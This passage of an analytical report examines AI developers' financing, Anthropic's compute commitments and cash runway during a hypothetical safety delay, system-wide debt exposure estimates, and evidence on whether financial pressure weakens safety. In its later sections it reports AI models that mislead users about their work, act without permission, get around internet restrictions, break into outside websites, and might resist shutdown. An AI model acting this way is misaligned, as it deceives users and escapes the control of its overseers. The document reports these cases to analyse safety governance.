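| Leases of Broadcom equipment | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
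| Google | $114.5 billion | No; it pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale and Lambda, two neoclouds | Up to $86 billion | Not reported |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |

The Los Angeles Times counts the SpaceX deal as non-cancellable, which makes Anthropic look less flexible than it is. But Anthropic's commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX rose by a total of $53 billion between the draft that reporters saw in September and the October prospectus.

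Anthropic has promised to pay much more than its customers have promised to pay it. Many customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. The five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue, though none accounted for more than 10 percent. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of revenue came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Trouble at one of those three companies could therefore reduce Anthropic's sales as well as its supply of computing power.

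### How long could Anthropic afford a delay?

Suppose Anthropic decides that its next major model is too dangerous to release, and its revenue stops growing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the power to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. The accounts make it possible to estimate how long the money would last, starting from 30 September 2026. The estimate assumes that:

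- Anthropic can use all of its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines, plus $104.8 billion from the listing and placement.
- It pays $70.7 billion of commitments in the first year and $117 billion in each later year. These payments cover all its computing.
- Its other costs stay at the third quarter's pace, about $30 billion a year.
- Revenue either stays at the third quarter's pace, $68 billion a year, or falls at once to half of that.
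- It raises no more money and cancels nothing.

| $ billion | Revenue stops growing | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | 251 | 251 |
| Yearly revenue | 68 | 34 |
| Shortfall in year 1 | 33 | 67 |
| Left after year 1 | 219 | 185 |
| Shortfall in each later year | 79 | 113 |
| Left after year 2 | 140 | 72 |
| Left after year 3 | 61 | None |
| Money runs out | July 2030 | May 2029 |

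Anthropic could therefore meet its commitments for about three years and nine months without growth, about two years and eight months if it lost half its revenue, and about two years with no revenue. A delay of a few months for extra testing would not threaten its survival.

Some of the assumptions are too harsh. The $30 billion of other costs includes share awards that use no cash and reseller fees that would shrink with sales. Payments would probably climb gradually to $117 billion rather than jump there in the second year. Others are too generous. Banks may refuse to lend to a company whose revenue has just halved, and Anthropic will spend part of the listing money on taxes linked to employees' shares. If the $70.7 billion leaves out rent to SpaceX that Anthropic could cancel, keeping those chips would cost extra.

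A fall by half is less extreme than it may sound, because more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. A delay would not eliminate all of that revenue, since many customers who switched to the newest Claude would otherwise have kept using the old one. But the best freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. A delay much longer than that could leave Anthropic charging high prices when customers could get a comparable model for less.

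Anthropic could also borrow the $42 billion that Broadcom has agreed to lend it, which would cover about six more months without growth, or four to five months at half the revenue. But a long pause could cause Anthropic to miss the loan's revenue conditions. The interest rate would then rise, adding about $1.7 billion a year if Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

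Investors would react long before the cash ran out. From the second year, Anthropic needs revenue of about $147 billion a year to cover its costs, slightly more than twice the third quarter's pace. At that quarter's growth rate of 45 percent, it would reach that level in about six months. If revenue had stopped growing instead, new lenders would expect the shortfall, and the share price would probably fall well before 2029. These expectations would put financial pressure on a safety decision before Anthropic missed any payment.

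### Amodei's pledge

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. The founders' votes, the trust and $251 billion of available money make his promise more believable than it would be from most companies.

Anthropic is more guarded in the prospectus. It warns investors that pursuing its public benefit may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful rivals. But thezvi, after reading the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators without waiting for other developers, but wants the whole industry to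 join before it carries out the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", its plan for slowing AI development. Amodei's pledge does not depend on the rest of the industry joining.

The business plan is also in tension with the pledge. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is for AI to help build better AI, and the company tells investors that rivals will beat it if this fails. Anthropic also warns that advanced models might resist shutdown or conceal information, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. If a model did so, the safest response might be to stop the work that Anthropic expects to keep it competitive.

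Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits the founders and the trust with delaying the general release of the powerful model Mythos for months in 2026, but he notes that Anthropic thought it was ahead of its rivals at the time. He argues that the company's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

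### What the filing leaves out

Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in October, as it had in five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). It supplied the figures on 2 November, so ordinary investors had seventeen days to study them before trading began. The total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may also have to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts. If all of that came due, its obligations would exceed $1 trillion.

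It is also unclear, according to the Los Angeles Times, what would happen if the trust's directors decided that the founders had lost their commitment to safety. There is no agreed way to measure the public benefit that the directors must weigh, and experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide freedom to choose its own measure.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic also does not explain how it divides its computing among training, research and customers. The company treats all its chips as one shared pool and says that customers want more than it can supply. Without that breakdown, an investor cannot tell how much computing goes to safety research, or whether that amount shrinks when there is not enough for paying customers.

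## System-wide estimates of exposure and loss

Anthropic's prospectus shows what one developer has promised to pay, but not who else would fail if it stopped paying. In 2026 central banks and economists tried to answer that question for the whole industry. Their figures vary widely, from $60 billion to more than $3 trillion, mostly because some estimate losses and others count all the commitments companies have signed.

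### How one failure can cause a second

The best-known model of contagion through cross-holdings comes from a 2014 paper by the economists Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson. In a simplified version, each company has assets of its own and may also own shares in the others. The value of company *i* is

*V*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the value of the company's own assets, *C*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of company *j* that it owns, and *b*ᵢ is the cost of failure. That cost is zero unless the company's value falls below a minimum, when the company fails and loses a fixed extra amount. For a neocloud, the minimum might be the value at which lenders refuse to refinance it, and the extra loss might come from losing customers and selling chips in a hurry.

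Each company's value depends on the others', so the equations must be solved together. In matrix form the solution is **V** = (**I** − **C**)⁻¹(**p** − **b**), where **I** is the identity matrix. An analyst solves this, checks whether any company's value has dropped below its minimum, subtracts the failure costs of those that have, and solves again until no more companies fail.

Suppose a neocloud owns 25 percent of a developer, the developer owns 20 percent of the neocloud, and a chip supplier owns 30 percent of the developer. Apart from these shareholdings, the developer's assets are worth $90 billion, the neocloud's $25 billion and the supplier's $40 billion. With the shareholdings included, the three companies are worth $100 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion.

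1. The developer's own assets lose $19 billion. Its total value falls to $80 billion, below its minimum of $85 billion, and it fails.
2. Failure costs it another $38 billion, which brings its value down to $40 billion.
3. The neocloud's quarter of the developer is now worth $10 billion instead of $25 billion, so the neocloud's value falls to $35 billion.
4. If the neocloud's minimum is $30 billion, it survives. If it has borrowed more and its minimum is $38 billion, it fails too, at a cost of $19 billion.
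5. In that case the developer's stake in the neocloud shrinks, and the developer's value falls again, to $36 billion.

| $ billion | Before | Only the developer fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Neocloud | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Supplier | 70 | 52 | 50.8 |
| Total loss to outside investors | 0 | 57 | 76 |

The same $19 billion shock costs outside investors three times that amount in one case and four times in the other. The two cases differ only in the neocloud's borrowing. The example also shows that adding up company values can overstate total assets. Before the shock, the three companies' values sum to $220 billion, but their own assets are worth only $155 billion. The other $65 billion comes from counting the same assets again through shareholdings.

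*Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (2015) summarises two measures from the 2014 paper. Integration is how much of each company the others own, and diversification is how many others each one invests in. Increasing either can make contagion more or less likely. For example, losses can spread when companies have a few links, but a company with many small holdings may have too little invested in any other company to fail with it. Swapping holdings at fair prices also cannot make the weakest company strictly safer, because a fair swap does not change that company's value.

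*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) explains that diversification helps much less if assets lose value together. Suppose the neocloud with the $38 billion minimum had swapped $10 billion of its developer shares for an unrelated asset before the shock. It would have been worth about $41 billion and survived. If it had instead bought shares in a second AI company, and those had halved in value in the same shock, it would have been worth $36 billion and failed.

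Applying the model to real AI companies requires knowing what each one owns, how far its value can fall before lenders stop lending to it, and what its failure would cost. Outsiders know some of what each company owns but can mostly only guess at the rest. The model also ignores timing, although a margin call can bring down a company within days even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

### A race that rewards overspending

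The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has studied why AI companies might invest too much. Its working paper *The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models the investment boom as a contest for a few dominant positions.

In a simpler textbook contest, *n* companies compete for a prize worth *R*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If each spends whatever maximises its own expected profit, together they spend *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of $100 billion, two companies would spend $50 billion and four would spend $75 billion. The prize is no bigger with four, so the extra $25 billion only helps companies take it from one another. If the prize then turns out to be worth $60 billion, the four companies together lose $15 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS's annual report for 2026 used the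 same kind of model and found that the industry's total payoff, after investment costs, could turn negative in bad scenarios.

Rungcharoenkitkul's model includes debt, circular financing and hardware that is hard to sell for other uses. He fitted it to company accounts and disclosed deals, and found that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, so about a third of the investment would be excess. The ratio rises to about 3 if demand responds less to falling prices. In the model, racing to invest early makes a bust more likely, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. In a separate network test, one company's failure could spread to others, especially when a few companies hold most of the links.

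The range from 1.5 to 3 is a reason for caution, because it depends on how customers would respond to prices that nobody has yet charged. Developers and cloud companies were still short of computing capacity in late 2026, which is some evidence that they had not yet overbuilt. But much of the capacity they have ordered will arrive later, and the paper warns about what happens if revenue then disappoints. It also allows that AI may prove productive enough to sustain the boom.

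### What the IMF and the Federal Reserve counted

In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, and in April the IMF thought the effect of circular financing on stability was modest. Both organisations sounded more alarmed later in the year, after companies had borrowed much more. According to Realtid's *IMF*, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, had argued in October 2025 that a correction need not spread because companies were funding most of the boom with equity rather than debt. That argument has become weaker because hyperscalers' share of the world's new investment-grade corporate bonds has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent since 2024.

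According to Financial Express (2026), the IMF examined 14 publicly disclosed deals since 2023 for its October 2026 stability report. The deals included about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised purchases. Most of the equity came from hyperscalers investing in financially weaker AI companies. About half the debt ($320 billion) was tied to the companies receiving the investment, and the investors guaranteed some of that $320 billion.

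The IMF's main concern was wrong-way risk, the danger that one customer's failure would hurt a supplier's shares, loans and expected sales at the same time. It found that most investors were financially sound and that the money and commitments were concentrated in a handful of recipients. It did not estimate how much the investors would lose. For the wider economy, it considered a scenario in which a reversal of AI investment lowers global output by as much as 0.4 percent by 2028, which would be much milder than the 2009 recession.

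The Federal Reserve's stability report of 13 November was broader in scope. The table combines its figures with those Fed governor Michael Barr gave in a speech three days later. Both sets of figures come from Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), Richter (2026) and Báo Mới's *Rủi ro AI đứng đầu khảo sát ổn định tài chính* (2026).

| What the Fed or Barr measured | Amount | What to bear in mind |
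|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing, January to October 2026 | Over $680 billion | Up from $130 billion in all of 2023 |
| Such debt outstanding in public markets | Over $1.1 trillion | Leaves out much private credit |
| Seven large companies' reported debt | Over $800 billion expected by the end of 2026 | Not all of it pays for AI |
| Their guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion | A maximum, before discounting |
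| Their leases that have not begun | About $1 trillion | Also before discounting |
| Cloud and chip companies' equity in developers and start-ups | Over $100 billion | Cumulative |
| Largest US banks' exposure | Close to $1 trillion | Includes big technology companies and utilities |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The widely quoted figure of more than $3 trillion is the sum of their guarantees, contract commitments and future leases. Barr counted debt separately, and the two components in the table reach $3 trillion without it, although Schroeder describes the figure as including debt.

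Most of the $3 trillion would never become a loss. It includes contracts for electricity that the companies expect to use every day, and guarantees they may never have to honor. The figure also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and SoftBank, so Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments count only where one of the seven companies covered has guaranteed them.

The bank figure is equally hard to interpret because it counts both loans to Microsoft, which could still be repaid in full during an AI slump, and loans to half-built data centres. A 5 percent loss on the full $1 trillion would cost the banks $50 billion, about a third of what the six largest American banks earned in 2024.

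### Two stress tests and a map

Stefan Hepp's stress test estimates losses directly. His article for Chicago Booth divides the debt by type:

- about $520 billion of hyperscalers' unsecured bonds
- about $250 billion of loans for data centres and similar projects
- about $200 billion of private credit, which is his own estimate
- roughly $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities
- about $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed against chips and other assets

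These total nearly $1.1 trillion, so Hepp's estimate of $60 billion to $140 billion in credit losses is 6 to 13 percent of the total. But he expects the strongest companies to pay higher interest in a slump rather than default. If hyperscalers' bonds suffered no losses, the same losses would be 11 to 26 percent of the remaining $545 billion. A private-credit fund could therefore lose heavily even if losses across the system were moderate.

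Hepp also estimates that AI-linked shares could lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, a hundred times the credit losses. Shareholders can lose that much while most borrowers keep paying. He assumes that private-credit funds and specialised AI funds would take the first credit losses and pass them on to the pension plans and endowments that invest in the funds, and to insurers owned by private-equity firms. Banks would lose less because they tend to be repaid earlier.

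His working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes how the boom could reverse. Long-term contracts raise companies' values, higher values let them borrow more, and the loans pay for more data centres. If investors start to doubt the contracts, values and borrowing both shrink. Because of this feedback, $140 billion is better treated as an estimate for one severe scenario than as a ceiling.

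According to Market Business News (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su mapped the industry's obligations in mid-2026 and modelled an expansion in which debt supplies nearly 60 percent of the money. To separate the effect of contagion from that of a common shock, they simulated a period of low productivity twice, and in the second run they stopped missed payments from spreading between the key companies. Private losses were about 30 percent lower in that run.

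If direct losses in Van Nieuwerburgh and Su's scenario were $70 billion, spillovers would add $30 billion. Contagion makes a slump much worse in this model, but more than two-thirds of the damage would happen without it. The October sell-off of neocloud shares fits the same pattern, since most of it looked like a common shock. They also found substantial equity cushions behind existing exposures, so the planned expansion is a bigger worry than the existing debt. They do not say how likely their scenario is.

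Both studies depend on knowing who deals with whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built the broadest public map of those relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model developers and related companies, ran Google searches for each month since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from the results. By October 2026 they had collected over 13,000 documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, of which about 4,500 appeared at least three times.

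The map can show loops of investment and supply, and it links each relationship to a document that anyone can check. Cen and colleagues avoided paid databases such as PitchBook to keep the sources public. But a public search cannot find private deals, and coverage is best around the 36 starting organisations. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek but not Zhipu, MiniMax, SoftBank or CoreWeave, although other organisations enter the map when a document mentions them. Even when a supplier is known to have invested in a developer, calculating contagion also requires the size of the stake and the terms of any debt.

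### Why the totals cannot be added

| Study | Method | Main result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS working paper | Model of a spending race, plus a network test | Investment 1.5 to 3 times the efficient level | Nobody can observe the efficient level |
| IMF | Count of 14 disclosed deals | $300 billion equity, $650 billion debt, $1.4 trillion promised purchases | Undisclosed deals |
| Federal Reserve | Debt, obligations and bank exposures | Over $3 trillion of obligations; about $1 trillion of bank exposure | Private credit and developers' own promises |
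| Hepp | Stress test by type of debt | $60 billion to $140 billion of credit losses | Supplier guarantees, which he could not measure reliably |
| Van Nieuwerburgh and Su | Simulation with and without spillovers | Spillovers cause about 30 percent of private losses | Future deals and their terms |
| Cen and colleagues | Automated search of public documents | About 9,700 linked organisations | Private deals and the sums involved |

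A single deal can appear in several of these totals. The vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic arranged about $34.5 billion of debt, Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of the rent, and Anthropic promised to pay roughly $36 billion. A lender, a guarantor and a tenant could each correctly report their own figure, but adding the three would give almost $100 billion for about $35 billion of chips.

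The estimates also differ in timing. The Fed's $680 billion is money raised over ten months, its $1.1 trillion is debt outstanding on a certain date, and the $3 trillion includes payments due over many years. According to Asianet Newsable, Barr warned that companies usually report off-balance-sheet obligations at face value but discount the debt on their balance sheets for the time until payment. At an interest rate of 6 percent, $100 billion of rent spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $65 billion today. Comparing $3 trillion of obligations with $800 billion of debt therefore exaggerates the gap.

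Figures with similar labels can differ. Barr counted just over $100 billion of suppliers' equity in developers and cloud start-ups, about a third of the IMF's $300 billion. The IMF may have included money that investors had promised but not yet paid, or money from other investors in the same deals. Hepp cites an S&P figure of $675 billion for hyperscalers' future leases, while the Fed, which counted more companies, reached about $1 trillion. In both cases, the larger figure could be right for its purpose.

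Hepp's loss estimate cannot simply be raised by 43 percent to allow for the spillovers that Van Nieuwerburgh and Su found. He measured credit losses, while they measured private losses more broadly, and his estimate may already include some of the same effects.

### Could an AI bust be another 2008?

The BIS made the most alarming comparison, warning in June that a repricing of risk could be "similarly disruptive" to credit markets as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). It named both higher interest rates and an AI bust as possible triggers. The warning was narrower than many headlines, since it concerned credit markets and did not predict that banks would collapse as they did in 2008.

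Hepp expects much smaller losses than those of the financial crisis. In 2010 the IMF estimated that banks would write down about $2.3 trillion because of that crisis, and the top of Hepp's range is 6 percent of that. Barr is also "less concerned about direct losses", because AI companies have borrowed relatively little so far and the largest banks have plenty of capital. He worries more about investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares.

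Much of the disagreement is about how quickly lenders and investors would have to sell. Hepp points to funds that can wait years for their money, so losses would emerge slowly. Barr points to hedge funds, whose borrowing the Fed found to be the highest since its data began in 2013. If share prices fell, these funds might have to sell at once and push prices down further. A forced sale happened on a small scale in July 2026, when the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI positions financed with heavy borrowing and its lenders demanded collateral, Realtid reports. AI companies continued to raise record sums afterwards.

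Hepp also assumes that banks are relatively protected because they are near the front of the queue for repayment. A commentary in Social Europe objects that banks also lend to private-credit funds, with the funds' own loans as collateral, so a bank could lose money on a data centre it did not finance directly. The same article argues that too little is known about who holds the middle layers of securitised private credit, which take losses after the riskiest layer and before the safest. If banks or their borrowers hold much of these layers, Hepp's account would understate the risk to banks.

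The amount of debt is also changing fast. Companies issued over $680 billion of computing debt in ten months, although Barr's confidence depends on borrowing being "still-limited". If total debt doubled and lenders lost the same share of it, Hepp's loss estimate would rise to between $120 billion and $280 billion. Those losses would still be far below those of 2008, but the equity cushions might also be thinner by then.

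On the evidence so far, Hepp and Barr have the better argument about bank failures. The BIS has a good argument about new loans, which could become unavailable long before lenders recorded large losses. CoreWeave, for example, could no longer sell unsecured bonds at a price it would accept, although it had not defaulted. A sudden stop in lending could severely harm a developer that needs new capacity every year, even if every large bank survived. Barr makes a similar point about suppliers' investments, which are a small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but "critical" to the companies that receive them.

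### Proposals for better disclosure

On 22 January 2026, senators wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They wanted the AI working group that Bessent had announced the month before to formally investigate AI debt. They also wanted the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that serves the council, to compel companies to hand over data.

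Parts of the letter are already outdated. It cited a forecast that bonds and other traditional debt would supply $200 billion of the funding for data centres by 2028. By Hepp's figures, hyperscalers alone issued more than that in bonds in 2025 and the first half of 2026, although not all of the money was for data centres. The letter put CoreWeave's borrowing at more than $14 billion, but by September the company owed about $47 billion. These changes strengthen the senators' case for collecting data, since forecasts went out of date within months.

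The request to compel data matters most because public filings will not list every lender to a private vehicle, and the research office can subpoena financial companies. It would be easier to use that power on a private-credit fund than on a chip maker or developer, so officials might still have to work out the chip maker's or developer's role in a deal from the lenders' records.

The Fed, whose chair sits on the council, provided some of the information the senators wanted when it published its November totals. Those totals were not a reply to the letter and do not show which developer's payments support which loans. Press accounts of the report mention no formal FSOC investigation. Regulators have proposed less frequent company accounts and fewer confidential reports from private funds, which would leave both the public and officials with less information.

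The IMF has called for more transparency about the financial links between AI companies. It also suggested special capital and concentration requirements for banks' AI exposures, according to Bentzien (2026), in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*. A concentration limit could make banks better informed as well as safer, because to comply, a bank would have to find out how many of its loans depended on the same developer, including loans to vehicles with unrelated names.

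Hepp wants investors to ask for much the same information: who ultimately supplies the cash, whether that customer can cancel, what happens when the debt falls due, who gets paid first, and where else in their portfolio the same customer appears. A large pension fund may be able to insist on answers, but a household with a small stake in that fund cannot, and neither can a safety researcher trying to work out how secure a developer's computing is.

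Van Nieuwerburgh and Su's work suggests that the most useful data would be a record of who pays whom and which guarantees cover the payment. Regulators could collect this for each large vehicle and publish totals by developer and guarantor, without revealing prices or when a developer expects new chips. Barr argues that opacity makes sell-offs worse because frightened investors cannot tell where the risk lies. If he is right, lenders would also benefit from publication.

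The BIS noted that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once, a problem that totals would not solve. American lenders usually file a public notice when they take chips or other equipment as collateral, but it is filed under the borrower's name, need not give the size of the loan and can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets". To check for a double pledge, a lender would need the name of every vehicle that might own the chips and a way to tell one rack from another. A shared register of serial numbers would make that check much easier.

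## Whether financial pressure changes safety decisions

A sudden stop in lending could leave a developer short of money and computing power. It is harder to tell whether it would also become less careful about safety, because none of the leading developers has yet come close to failing. Economists have studied the question in older industries, where officials record accidents, injuries and deaths.

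### Airlines, workplaces and nursing homes

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) used data from 1957 to 1986 to compare the profits of 35 large American airlines with their accidents the following year. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), it had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it does not just reflect some managers being good at both profits and safety.

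Smaller airlines accounted for most of the effect. Among the largest, profits had no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because those airlines could raise money more easily or because federal inspectors watched them more closely. Accidents are rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but reports of less serious incidents showed a similar difference between small and large airlines.

Peter Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern. The airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent level, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. One explanation is that managers who are close to a target can reach it by making small cuts. Caskey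 and Ozel (2017) similarly found more workplace injuries at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts.

Debt, as well as profit, seems to affect workplace safety. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries rose by about 5.6 percent the next year. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

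Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for changes in companies' cash that had little to do with safety. They used a 2004 tax break on foreign profits, debts that happened to fall due during the 2008 financial crisis, and oil-price swings that changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses. These tests suggest that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers injuries by 8 to 12 percent. None is conclusive, and the oil test covers only 19 companies. The 2008 test most closely matches the situation of a developer or neocloud that cannot refinance.

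Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits appear slowly and are mainly accidents that don't happen. Most companies do not track how much they spend on safety. Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that safety worsens after a company breaks a loan condition and its creditors intervene. Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw object that that study's sample was small and that rule violations are a poor guide to injuries.

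The largest effect comes from nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American homes that private-equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. These firms typically borrow heavily to buy companies, and interest payments at the homes more than tripled. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, so the researchers used distance to separate the effect of the owner from differences between patients. They estimate that going to one of these homes made a short-stay patient 11 percent more likely to die during the stay or in the 90 days after it. Nursing assistants' hours fell by 3 percent, and quality fell most at homes with large debts. But some patients did slightly better, and the researchers could not fully correct for how the firms chose which homes to buy.

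Private-equity ownership does not always make a business more dangerous. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that workplace injuries fell after buyouts, and suggested that private owners feel less pressure to produce short-term results. Nursing-home patients may also be easier to shortchange than factory workers, because many cannot judge their care and the government pays most of the bill.

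Frontier developers have several of the features that make safety easy to cut. Outsiders cannot see most of their safety work, and a serious accident would mostly hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Developers are large companies, like the airlines whose safety did not clearly depend on profits, but no regulator inspects them as closely as an airline. The size of the effect at airlines cannot be applied to AI developers, because Rose could count hundreds of accidents, whereas the AI accidents that worry researchers most have never happened.

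### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back by 22 November, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving.

OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to withstand this kind of pressure. McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reports. Investors had no votes on the board but could influence it in other ways. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that sale at risk. Press reports at the time said Thrive and Microsoft wanted him back.

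Microsoft also offered jobs to Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse and wanted to stop Altman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News. The offer protected Microsoft's investment and made it much easier for staff to threaten to leave. By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

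Money clearly helped decide who controlled OpenAI, but it is hard to know how much it mattered. Staff had other reasons to revolt, including loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. He voted to remove Altman and then signed the staff letter.

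The dispute was also only partly about safety. Toner later accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, but Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that the board had dismissed Altman over a disagreement about safety.

The pressure came from people who expected to profit from OpenAI's success, above all employees with shares to sell, and not from a shortage of money at the company. Any board that confronts a popular chief executive just before a share sale could face the same pressure.

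### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

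This is a rare case of a frontier developer giving up expected sales because of safety tests. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for software developers and had launched products for them at past conferences. Mint reports that OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

OpenAI could afford the decision. It was well funded after its share sale earlier in the year, and customers could keep using the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

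Releasing the model might also have cost more than holding it back. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and entered Australian government websites without permission. On the day it announced its decision, OpenAI apologised for its slow response to the Australian incident, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Altman had admitted three days earlier that the company was disclosing incidents more slowly than it wanted, Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports. Politicians from both main American parties were backing limits on AI development, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers do not want a model that lies about its work, and another scandal could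 have brought lawsuits and new rules.

The case shows that a well-funded developer will hold back a model when caution also makes some business sense. The test would be tougher if the developer's next loan depended on the launch. OpenAI's revenue reportedly fell short of its target later in the year, so its next decision of this kind may be harder.

### What developers reveal about safety budgets

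If financial pressure leads to safety cuts, the cuts should show up in budgets, but developers publish very little about their budgets. SpaceX and Zhipu give no separate figure for safety spending. Anthropic has published safety work's share of the computing power it used for AI research, which was 6 percent between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work here covers testing models, studying how they work internally and making them behave as people intend. In research led by AI agents, its share was 12 percent.

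The 6 percent may understate Anthropic's safety effort. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counts work as capability research if it advances safety and capability equally. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a large model, so its share of staff could be higher than 6 percent.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6 to 12 percent of the company's "computing resources" as going to safety, but the figures cover only research, not the chips that serve customers. The sum is still large. If half of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter went to research, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million.

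One week of data cannot show whether the share going to safety research falls when money or chips are scarce. Anthropic plans to publish the figure regularly, and a longer series could show whether safety research shrinks after a bad quarter. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promises to let outside evaluators check its numbers.

Outside checks have limits too. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were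 commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot check METR's conclusion.

OpenAI's experience shows why a promised budget is weaker evidence than a measured one. In July 2023 it promised a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to press reports in 2024, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing that much. It disbanded the team in May 2024. OpenAI was not in financial distress, but it still gave other uses of scarce chips priority over safety research.

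### Would a developer in trouble cut corners?

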